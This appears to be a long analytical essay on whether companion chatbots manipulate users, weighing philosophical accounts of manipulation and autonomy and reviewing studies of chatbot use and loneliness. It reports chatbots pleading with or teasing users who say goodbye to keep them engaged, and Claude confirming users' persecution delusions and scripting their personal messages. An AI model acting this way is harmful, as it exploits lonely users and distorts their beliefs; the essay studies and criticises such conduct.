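The philosophers Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo define manipulation by its relation to reasons. Gorin calls it influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On Renzo's view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo's view explains why the way Irving keeps Tonya from going back to her partner is manipulative. She has good reason to stay away, but she doesn't stay away for that reason.

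Renzo stresses that manipulators use people's judgement rather than switch it off. This describes the plea very well, because responding to someone who says they need you is usually a sign of good character, and the chatbot uses that response to keep a customer in the app. The tease interferes by withholding what the user needs to know to decide whether to stay, since the chatbot reveals the "one more thing" only after the user has stayed.

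Akbulut and colleagues based their tests of Gemini on the related idea that manipulation compromises a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. But anyone who defines manipulation by reasons has to decide which reasons count. A lonely user has a reason to stay, because company makes tonight easier, but also has a reason to leave, because losing sleep will make tomorrow harder. Mark's case is also a problem for such definitions, because he gives Carola a new reason to eat and she responds to it correctly.

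Klenk shifts attention from the person influenced to the one doing the influencing. In Klenk's definition, M manipulates S when

(a) M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and

(b) M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons S has for it.

Klenk has called such influence careless, negligent and indifferent. Manipulators in this sense may give good reasons if those happen to work. Gorin describes a politician who wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment, without trickery or pressure, but doesn't care about the environment. On Klenk's account, this still looks manipulative because the politician would have used whatever worked. People who think the politician is merely a hypocrite will find the example less convincing.

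Both farewell replies are manipulative on this account if someone chose them simply because they keep people talking. But the definition also covers many other influences, such as a parent coaxing a toddler into a coat without explaining the weather. Klenk accepts this, and says that lovers, parents and bantering friends often manipulate each other without doing anything wrong. Calling a reply manipulative in this sense is therefore not yet a criticism.

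Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that no strict definition will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well this image fits depends on several features:

- The influencer intends to work on the target in this mechanical way.
- The influence gets into the target's head.
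- It exploits the target's psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects the target doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

None of these features is necessary for manipulation, and most come in degrees. The plea is a strong but imperfect case because it exploits kindness or loneliness and delays people who have just said they want to leave, but does so fairly openly. The tease is less transparent, but it is a milder case because it exploits only curiosity and is the kind of thing friends say. This explains well why people disagree about the tease, but it doesn't settle where a regulator should draw the line. Cohen also counts it as manipulation to soothe a shy person's insecurities so that a conversation goes better, and concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. That is hard to reconcile with how most people use the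 word.

Here are the verdicts, on the assumption that a person chose each reply in order to keep the user talking.

| Account | The tease | The plea |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, while the user takes it for an afterthought | No, unless a hidden motive is enough |
| Trickery | Only if what follows is false or not worth the attention | Yes |
| Pressure | Barely | Yes |
| Mistake | Yes, if the user stays against their better judgement | Yes, if the user believes it or gives in against their better judgement |
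| Interference with reasons | Yes, because it holds back what the user needs to decide | Yes |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster of features | A mild case | A strong case |

Only the hidden influence account implies that the plea is mostly not manipulative, and the evidence on flattery is a good reason not to rely on that account. The case against the tease is weaker than the case against the plea, which is a problem for critics of chatbots because the tease is more effective. Philosophers also still disagree about the definitions. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, present a debate between Noggle and Cohen, with commentaries by four other authors to follow in March 2027.

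### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

Gorin, Renzo, and Susser and colleagues all define manipulation as intentional. But perhaps nobody chose the words of a trained chatbot, because an app like Chai's sends the reply that its reward model scores highest.

Ordinary usage gives some support to the view that manipulation must be intentional. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, an apology that includes the words "I didn't realize I was manipulating you". It sounds odd because we assume that manipulators know what they are doing. But Baron requires only that they aim to get their way and are reckless about how, and she thinks they can be unaware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem manipulative, although Joan doesn't consciously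 intend the guilt they cause.

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. It gives five possible answers to whether such a system manipulates people. These answers have different implications for a reward model that scores only whether the user replies.

1. **Manipulation requires no intention or state of mind.** Only the reply and its effects matter. The system manipulates a user when it sends the plea but not when it sends a plain answer about boiling an egg. The difficulty is that a mirage also gives a traveller a false belief, and nobody thinks the desert is manipulative. The definition would need some other way to exclude accidents.
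2. **Manipulation requires intention, so these systems don't manipulate.** The plea would be manipulation if an employee had written it into a script, but not if training had produced it. A company could then avoid the charge by never looking at what its chatbot tells people.
3. **Full manipulation requires intention, but technology can manipulate in a looser sense.** Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. This gives the reward model's plea a name, but leaves open whether users can object to it as they would to manipulation by a friend.
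4. **Manipulation is a lack of concern for how one's influence works.** This is Klenk's view. The reward model's score contains nothing except the chance of a reply, so the system shows no such concern at all. Everything it selects comes under suspicion, including the advice about eggs.
5. **The manipulation comes from the designer, who needn't have intended it.** It is enough that the designer didn't take sufficient care to keep the system from manipulating people. The reward model alone then can't settle the matter. One would have to know whether the company read the winning replies, whether it tested for pleading and what it did about the results.

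Klenk compares such systems to software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most effective one. The site's owner may want only more sales but end up with a dark pattern. Klenk wrote about chatbots that optimise their influence on users as a future possibility, but Chai had described one the year before.

Klenk also recognises the risk that every generative AI system will count as manipulative, which would make the word useless. He suggests that it might help to compare what the system sent with what it would have sent if its aim had been to show the user their reasons. "Six minutes, then into cold water" would pass, because a system with that aim would have sent much the same thing, but the plea would fail. This comparison seems workable for simple questions, but it is much less clear what the ideal reply would be in a chat about someone's day.

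The second answer is the least attractive, since it rewards companies for not checking how their systems affect people. The first and fifth are more compatible than they appear in the list, because they answer different questions. An engineer deciding whether to remove a reply needs to know only how it influences people, but to judge whether the company has manipulated anyone, we need to know what the company could have foreseen and what it did.

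Investigators can also look for evidence of intention outside the training method. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions the product's purpose, its user's intention and its foreseeable effects. One of its examples is marketing that promises users "an actual emotional connection". Such advertising makes it hard for the company to claim that users' attachment surprised it, though it doesn't prove that the company wanted its AI to plead with users who say goodbye.

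### "All design is manipulation"

Bowles (2022) argues in *If you think all design is manipulation, please stop designing* that design influences and persuades, but that "if it manipulates, something's wrong". Bowles had asked other designers when design becomes manipulation, and the most common answer was that all design is manipulation and that this is fine because the word is ethically neutral. In reply, Bowles asked whether they would proudly tell their spouse that they had spent the day manipulating people.

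Citing Cohen's neutral definition of manipulation wouldn't do much to defend the designers, because we would still want to know which cases of manipulation are wrong.

Some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a chatbot has to answer a goodbye somehow, even if only with silence. A warm answer will probably bring a few more people back than a curt one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, with a story about a crowded subway car, that the inevitability of some influence doesn't excuse every instance of it. Jones, on the way to a job interview, can't help bumping into other passengers, but deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

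Likewise, the fact that any farewell has some effect doesn't excuse a company for seeking the one that best stops people from leaving. But the story doesn't show that every deliberate use of unavoidable influence is exploitation. Jones could also have leaned on someone to keep them from falling. We object to the bump because it harms the rival, and to object to a chatbot's farewell we have to say what is wrong with it, for instance that it lies to users or makes them feel guilty for leaving.

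### Warmth, jokes and stories

Appealing to feelings isn't enough to make a reply manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they aren't obviously manipulative. Wording alone doesn't determine whether a reply is manipulative either. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on who says it and why. Software that only searches chatbot replies for emotional language will therefore flag many replies that aren't manipulative.

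If a chatbot answers a goodbye with "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow," it puts no pressure on the user and gives them no reason to stay. The words could mislead by suggesting that somebody cares, but hardly anyone takes a shop assistant's "Have a nice day" as a declaration of friendship. By contrast, "I was just thinking about you" describes something that didn't happen, and a lonely person might well believe it. On most of the accounts, then, ordinary warmth is acceptable unless it includes false claims about the chatbot's life.

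Humour is an easier case. A funny joke gives people a reason to keep talking to a chatbot, and they can judge for themselves whether it is funny. Humour would become manipulative if the chatbot made a joke whenever someone asked how to cancel their subscription.

Stories are the hardest of the three, because a cliffhanger works just like the tease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions playing on the emotions in drama as a case where manipulation may not be wrong, and Jongepier and Klenk suggest much the same about artists. People choose a thriller because they want it to grip them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a ghost story has made a similar choice and can't reasonably complain about suspense. But if they say they have to sleep and the chatbot replies that the door is slowly opening, it is using suspense to keep them there despite what they just said.

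Some users, however, ask for another chapter at one in the morning after promising themselves they would stop at midnight. On the trickery and pressure accounts this isn't manipulation, because the chatbot has neither deceived nor pressured them. On the mistake account it might be, if the company designed the chapters to overcome people's resolve. Because the case is unclear, critics would do better to object to the lost sleep than to call the design manipulative.

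## Why manipulation is wrong and what it does to autonomy

Suppose Martin is in bed at eleven, talking to a companion app. He has to be at work by eight and wants to sleep. He also wants to keep chatting, and wishes that desire were weaker. He types goodnight, the app replies that it exists only for him and needs him, and he keeps chatting until a quarter past twelve. Many people would say the company has done Martin a small wrong by interfering with his autonomy. Whether they are right depends on what autonomy is, and there are at least four serious accounts of it.

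### What Martin loses

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Martin's desires to sleep and to chat are first-order desires, and his wish that the desire to chat were weaker is a second-order one. On the account of autonomy that grew out of this idea, people govern themselves when they are moved by a desire they want to be moved by. Frankfurt's example of failure is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while hating the craving for it. Martin's case is a mild version of this, and the plea strengthens the desire he wants to be weaker.

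But suppose that after six months of such nights Martin stops minding. He now thinks of himself as a night owl with a devoted companion, and he approves of his desire to chat. By Frankfurt's test he has recovered his autonomy, although the only change is that the app now influences what he approves of as well as what he wants. Thorough manipulation would then be less objectionable than clumsy manipulation, which can't be right.

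John Christman's remedy is to look at how the desire arose. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they wouldn't reject it on learning how they came to have it, as long as the same influence hasn't distorted their thinking. An outside cause doesn't disqualify a desire, since every desire has one. If Martin got his taste for late-night talk from a grandmother who told stories, he would probably be glad to remember it. He might reject the desire on learning that software had compared several replies at every turn and sent the one most likely to keep him typing. If he didn't mind, the desire would count as his. That seems fair to Martin, but the test is hard for anyone else to apply because it depends on how he would react to facts that companies rarely publish.

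In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous person needs certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. The plea doesn't reduce Martin's options, since he can still close the app. Raz thought manipulation typically leaves options intact and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this account, Martin loses independence even on nights when he approves of staying up. If he chats at midnight because he has moved to a town where he knows nobody, he also has too few options, but the app didn't cause that and a politer farewell wouldn't fix it. Raz's account makes freedom from manipulation part of what autonomy means, so using it to explain why manipulation is bad for autonomy would be circular.

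The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define autonomy in terms of experience instead. In *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, Calvo, Peters and colleagues apply Ryan and Deci's theory to technology. On this view, people act autonomously when they act willingly and endorse what they are doing. They needn't act alone, so Martin could let an app set his bedtime and remain autonomous if he did so willingly. Pressure that undermines autonomy can also come from within, so Calvo and colleagues treat remarks such as "I can't help it" as signs that a person isn't acting fully autonomously, even if they opened the app themselves.

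This account has the advantage that researchers can measure what it describes. People who feel more autonomous at work, in class or in a clinic tend to persist longer and feel better. But someone who is skilfully deceived also feels perfectly willing. Calvo and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement that there be no deception or deliberate misinformation, which is sensible but implies that feeling willing isn't enough.

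On the first night, Martin has grounds for complaint under all four accounts. After six months he is content, and neither his feelings nor his second-order desires would reveal a problem. A company that checks only whether users are satisfied would therefore miss the deepest cases, if there are any.

### Is lost autonomy what makes manipulation wrong?

In 2005, Sarah Buss raised two objections to the usual view that manipulation undermines autonomy. The first is that manipulators depend on people's choices rather than taking them away, because manipulation works only if the person decides to do what the manipulator wants. Buss argues that someone who is still choosing is still autonomous.

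Part of the dispute is about what "autonomy" means. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, distinguishes several things that people call autonomy. Agential autonomy requires only that what someone does is a genuine action of theirs, while personal autonomy requires that they direct their conduct by the values they cherish most. Buss is right about agential autonomy, since Martin's actions were his own. But he can have that and still spend the night in a way that conflicts with what he cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a similar reply. Someone with a false belief may keep their values and their powers of reasoning and still be less able to achieve their chosen goals. If Martin believes that the app suffers when he leaves, he may reason impeccably from that belief and sleep badly as a result.

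Buss's second objection is that an autonomous person wouldn't want to be rid of manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. The main example is romantic love. People who are falling for each other often hide how keen they are, and few would want to replace all of this with frank statements of intent. Defenders of the autonomy view can rightly reply that these cases aren't wrongful, but they still have to explain why courtship is acceptable and the plea is not.

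Patricia Greenspan has a better explanation. She holds that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and that autonomy is less central in small personal relationships than elsewhere. Two people who are flirting both know roughly what is going on, and either may get hurt. Martin's relationship is with a company that promises him a friend in its advertising, but he is a customer, and the company loses nothing if he is exhausted tomorrow.

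Manipulation that helps its target is harder for the autonomy view to explain. Imagine that the app falsely tells Martin at eleven that its servers are about to close for maintenance, so he goes to sleep, as he wanted to. By Frankfurt's test, the lie has made him more autonomous. The encyclopedia describes a similar case in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers and improves the student's judgement. If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, neither the lie nor the teacher's trick is wrong.

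Some defenders accept that. Others say such tricks briefly undermine autonomy and strengthen it overall, so the wrong is real but outweighed. This second answer is more convincing because it explains why an honest reminder would have been better. It still does not explain what Martin lost in that moment, when he did exactly what he wanted.

Massimo Renzo writes that when someone manipulates us, our agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". The plea does this by using Martin's kindness. Renzo sees such cooption as a special case of treating a person merely as a means, which Kant prohibited. His account also covers the maintenance lie, because even though the lie is meant for Martin's own good, somebody else has decided what he will do tonight and arranged his beliefs accordingly. The account explains better than lost autonomy does why people resent manipulation that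 did them no harm. It fits less well when nobody at the company intended the plea, since it is then unclear who was using Martin.

Another objection doesn't depend on Kant. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues that manipulation replaces the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with those of outsiders who know less. The company may have records of when Martin usually replies, but its software has no information about how a bad morning would affect him. The objection also applies to the helpful lie, because whoever designed it was guessing what he needed. The argument is weaker when the person regularly regrets the choice they make on their own.

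### Does manipulation have a wrong of its own?

In an abstract in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Sophie Gibert rejects the idea that manipulation is wrong because it prevents people from acting autonomously. On what Gibert calls the Reductive View, manipulating someone is wrong only when it infringes some other right they have against interference.

Gibert relies on cases in which manipulation seems fine, and *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) retells several of them. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent into making risky plays. A negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. Each makes the other person reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong.

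Parmer disagrees. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for tricking him or for locking him up, yet locking people up is still wrong unless something justifies it. Sports and negotiations have conventions that allow some trickery, so its being acceptable there doesn't show that manipulation is innocent elsewhere. Parmer also criticises Gibert's treatment of a case in which Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert grants that this is wrong and explains it by a right not to be misled. Parmer finds it odd that people should have this right but no right against being manipulated.

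Both sides can condemn the plea, because it misleads Martin about what the app is. They may disagree about the tease. If the "one more thing" turns out to be true and interesting, nobody has been misled, and on Gibert's view a critic would have to say which right the company infringed. Parmer's point about conventions partly supports the critic. A basketball player knows that her opponent wants her to miss, but a company that advertises friendship has led its customers to expect goodwill, so it can't excuse its tactics as part of a game.

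### "Adults choose these products"

Defenders of engaging products reply that nobody forces adults to use a companion app, that many choose to, and that users know more about their own lives than outsiders do. This is a strong argument, and Sunstein's point about people's knowledge of their own lives supports it. It is also the usual reason for letting adults drink and play video games as they choose. But it assumes that users consent to what the company does and that their use shows what they prefer.

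Martin accepted the terms of service and chose to send every message, but he may never have agreed to let a company select the replies that would make it hardest for him to leave. Calvo and colleagues argue that people's autonomy suffers when a company doesn't disclose how it uses their behaviour, especially if knowing would have changed their choice. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. By the same reasoning, Martin's decision to stay can't excuse the plea that produced it.

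Consent given beforehand, however, can justify such tactics. If Martin had set up a jealous, clinging character because he enjoys the drama, the plea at eleven would be part of what he asked for. If he had asked the app to use any trick it liked to get him to bed, the maintenance lie would hardly be objectionable. A company that wants to rely on consent could ask users in plain words whether they would like replies chosen to keep them talking longer. Some adults would say yes, and in their case consent would be a good defence.

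The inference from use to preference is weaker. Martin's 75 minutes show, at most, that each time he looked at the latest message he preferred answering it to sleeping. Nobody offered him the same app with a plain goodnight, so his use doesn't show which version he prefers. People will sometimes pay for a tool that restrains them, as the experiment with phone limits found.

Even people with perfect self-control can end up using something they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram through experiments with college students who had money at stake. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) uses a common method for getting honest answers in such experiments. People see a list of cash offers for deactivating Instagram for a month and mark the ones they would accept. Any of the offers may be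 real, so people gain nothing by exaggerating how much money they would need.

Suppose a student would want $40 to leave Instagram for a month. The standard measure values Instagram at $40 a month to that student, but it assumes that everyone else stays, so the $40 includes compensation for being the only one who has left. Suppose the same student would pay $10 for the whole campus to quit together. Then the student is worse off because Instagram exists, and still has good reason to open it every day. Bursztyn and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, which they call a product market trap. By the standard measure the platforms benefited the students, but the result turned negative once the economists counted the costs that a platform imposes on people who don't use it.

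The finding shows that heavy use doesn't prove a product is good for its users. It is harder to apply to companion apps, because people mostly use those alone, and Martin wouldn't miss any parties if he deleted his. Even an honest platform could also create such a trap without manipulating anyone.

### Disapproval dressed up as concern

In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sarah Skwire accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" and lower in class than they are. Skwire thought that when they saw choices they considered foolish, they concluded that somebody must have manipulated the people who made them.

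It is easy to make this mistake about companion apps. A widower who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may strike a busy professor as a victim, though he may simply like it better than television. If the critic's only evidence of manipulation is that he chose the chatbot, Skwire's charge is fair. (Whether some ways of spending an evening are better than others is a separate matter, and one on which liberals often want the state to stay neutral.)

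The charge has much less force against the complaint about the plea. Anyone can find the plea in a transcript without knowing how the user spends their time or what they earn, and Martin himself judged that he stayed up too late. Critics can mostly avoid contempt by pointing to the method a company used and to its users' own standards.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Lost autonomy is difficult to measure in real use because transcripts seldom show what people value. The largest attempt so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

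The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Avoiding disempowerment is close to living by one's own values, but it also requires accurate beliefs. Since the researchers usually couldn't observe these conditions, they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of them. A patient's reliance on a doctor has such potential, and whether it does any harm depends on the doctor.

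Other Claude models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", so no person had to read it. They also checked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | An example rated severe | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI could distort the user's beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
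| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | "I only trust your ethical guidance" | None found |
| Action | The user leaves value-laden decisions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

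In the worst cases, Claude answered users' stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". It agreed with what users already believed much more often than it invented facts. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages for people and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most people who had acted on a false belief kept believing it.

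Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, partly because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret. So a good rating is weak evidence that a conversation served the user well, particularly when the user cannot notice the damage.

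The researchers tested whether training on such ratings makes things worse, using 360 artificial conversations designed to draw a model into taking over. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best, much as Chai did. This did not clearly raise or lower the share of disempowering replies. The reward model had learned to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, so the result is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's method but is little evidence about training on engagement alone.

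The rates are rough estimates. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe", and small errors matter when events are this rare. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation. They think they undercounted real harm, since people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so. In the rated conversations, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

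Skwire's charge applies here too, because somebody had to decide what counts as handing over too much. A person who asks what to say to an ex may be deferring willingly, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't bad in itself. Most of these users asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, so the study is evidence about autonomy more than about manipulation. It would also miss Martin. He acts against his values every night, but his transcript is a pleasant chat that ends at a quarter past twelve, with no sign of the conflict unless he mentions it to the chatbot.

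### How the argument changes for children

The defence that adults choose these products doesn't cover children. As Calvo and colleagues summarise Kant's view, self-government requires mental capacities that children are widely thought to lack. These capacities develop gradually, and a sixteen-year-old has far more of them than an eight-year-old. But a ten-year-old who taps "I agree" gives only weak consent, and the hours the child then spends on the app are poor evidence of a considered preference.

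Christman's account suggests that manipulative design may damage a child's autonomy more than an adult's. Martin had settled views about sleep and friendship before he downloaded the app, and he can judge his late nights by them. An eleven-year-old is still forming such views. If a companion that never disagrees and never ends a conversation helps to form the child's idea of friendship, the child may grow up to judge the app by standards it helped to set, and find nothing wrong with it.

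Parents may coax a small child without giving reasons because they are responsible for the child and usually act for the child's good. A company that uses the same methods to lengthen sessions has no such role and can't claim the same excuse. Skwire's charge is also much weaker for children, since overruling a child's choice needn't express contempt. It still applies in part to teenagers, who may have good reasons to want a private place to talk.

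There is little direct evidence on minors. The trial of friendly chatbots recruited adults, and Sharma and colleagues don't report results by age. But *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings on social media, shows how a product can weaken a user's decision to leave. TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat all required users to verify the account before deleting it. Instagram also put the delete control in a separate accounts menu, prominently displayed the milder option of deactivation along the way and made users select a reason for leaving. One participant stopped when asked to choose between the two options and at first considered deactivating. Verification is reasonable because it keeps someone else from deleting the account. The other steps mainly give teenagers who have decided to quit more chances to change their minds.

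## What is known about effects on wellbeing

Martin regrets his late nights with the companion app, but people can regret a habit that does them no lasting harm. Whether this one harms him depends partly on what we measure. His mood is how he feels at a given moment, and it may be excellent at midnight. His life satisfaction is his judgement of how his life is going overall. He is lonely if his relationships fall short of the ones he wants, and isolated if he has little contact with people, whether or not he minds. A clinician would also ask about symptoms, such as hopelessness, and about functioning, such as whether he sleeps and gets to work on time.

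An app can easily improve one aspect of wellbeing and worsen another. Its patient replies every evening might lift Martin's mood and make him feel less lonely while he sees less of his friends. The app would then look good in a survey taken right after a chat, but bad in one a month later that asked how often he eats with other people.

### A month with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the first long trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Three groups used text only, three used a voice with a distant, professional manner, and three used a voice with a more engaging personality. Within each set of three, one group got daily prompts about personal matters,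 such as a treasured memory, another got prompts about practical matters, such as budgeting, and the third could talk about anything.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused either change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and if unhappier people were more likely to drop out, the averages are too favourable.

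The randomised comparisons between groups are the best evidence about design. Fang and colleagues first reported that people who used either voice version of the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who used text. People who had personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than people who had open-ended ones. These differences appeared after the researchers adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot. Participants chose how long to chat after trying their version, so the adjustment partly undoes the randomisation. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Kirk and colleagues' trial of friendly and cold chatbots also found no clear difference in health.

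Trial participants who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) divided the participants into tenths by total use. Most people did little more than the required minutes, and the clearest falls in socialising and rises in dependence were among the heaviest users. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond that minimum, so these results don't establish that heavy use caused the differences.

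### Why heavy use and loneliness can go together

Suppose 100 people start a month-long chatbot study, each with a loneliness score of 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 4. During the month, 20 of them go through a breakup. Their evenings are now empty, so they use the chatbot for 20 minutes a day, while everyone else uses it for five. The breakup alone would have raised their loneliness to 2.7, but using the chatbot helps a little and they finish at 2.5. The other 80 finish at 2.0.

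The heavy users end the month half a point lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot made them less lonely than they would have been without it. Adjusting for initial loneliness wouldn't reveal this benefit, because everyone started at the same level. The same correlation would appear if long chats instead kept people at home and made them lonely.

Longer studies give slightly clearer evidence. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected went on to use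 chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict how connected people felt afterwards.

Both could be true, which would create a vicious circle, but it is hard to draw conclusions from a result that depends this much on the questionnaire. The study was also exploratory, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Folk cautioned in an interview with 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could explain the link.

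### A small group of emotional users

Phang and colleagues also studied everyday use of ChatGPT, focusing on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with the chatbot aloud. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signals, so that nobody had to read them.

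The software almost never detected most of these signals, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in the typical power user's conversations. It detected them regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Over time, most users stayed the same or became less emotional, while a small group became more so. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the increase in that group.

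A short survey also received 4,076 replies. Power users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, and few people in either group did. Users chose whether to answer, and those who had become attached may have been more or less willing to say so. The conversations date from late 2024, before the flattering GPT-4o update, and ChatGPT isn't sold as a companion. Still, if emotional use is this concentrated, a study of average users could miss a serious effect on the few people who rely on a chatbot most.

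### Experiments in which a companion helped

Some of the best evidence that companions do people good comes from De Freitas, who later studied the pleading farewells. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and other researchers, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, YouTube, video games and social media did little for loneliness, and an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. People who were lonelier to begin with felt better after using the companion, and feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

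The longest of these experiments lasted a week, so they are evidence of relief during and soon after a conversation. That relief is valuable, especially for someone with nobody else to talk to at night. But a companion could provide it every evening for a week without improving the underlying problem, and a week is too short to show whether people come to need the companion or stop calling their friends.

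Many older people have lost a partner or find it hard to get out, so they are a natural group to help. Osmonbekov (2026), *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a Fortune article, describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger commented that this couldn't replace human relationships, "but it's not nothing". *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of a smart speaker were less lonely two months later. In a 12-week study of 50 people who lived alone with chronic pain, loneliness fell among those who followed an enhanced set of voice-assistant routines.

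Most such studies compare people before and after use, and people often sign up when they are feeling particularly bad, so some would have improved anyway. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, pooled 17 before-and-after studies of older people. Nine of the studies used robots, whose effects may be very different from those of a phone app.

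Randomised trials account for people getting better anyway, but few have been done with older adults. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three, with 190 participants in total. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, which would be large, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. That range includes both a very large benefit and serious harm, so we can conclude almost nothing from the pooled result yet.

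The evidence is stronger for chatbots that deliver structured therapy. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and concluded that therapy chatbots can reduce symptoms in the short term in some settings. They described the evidence as still "emerging" that open-ended companions reduce loneliness over the long term. Several of the early therapy studies had a conflict of interest, because employees of the companies involved carried them out entirely or mostly by themselves (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Engagement-Optimized Care*).

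### Longer trials with less encouraging results

The benefits look weaker when trials last for several weeks. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships, but the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two. The chats may have encouraged people to look for company, or left them wanting something the chatbot couldn't give. These explanations have opposite implications for wellbeing, and a rating of desire can't distinguish between them.

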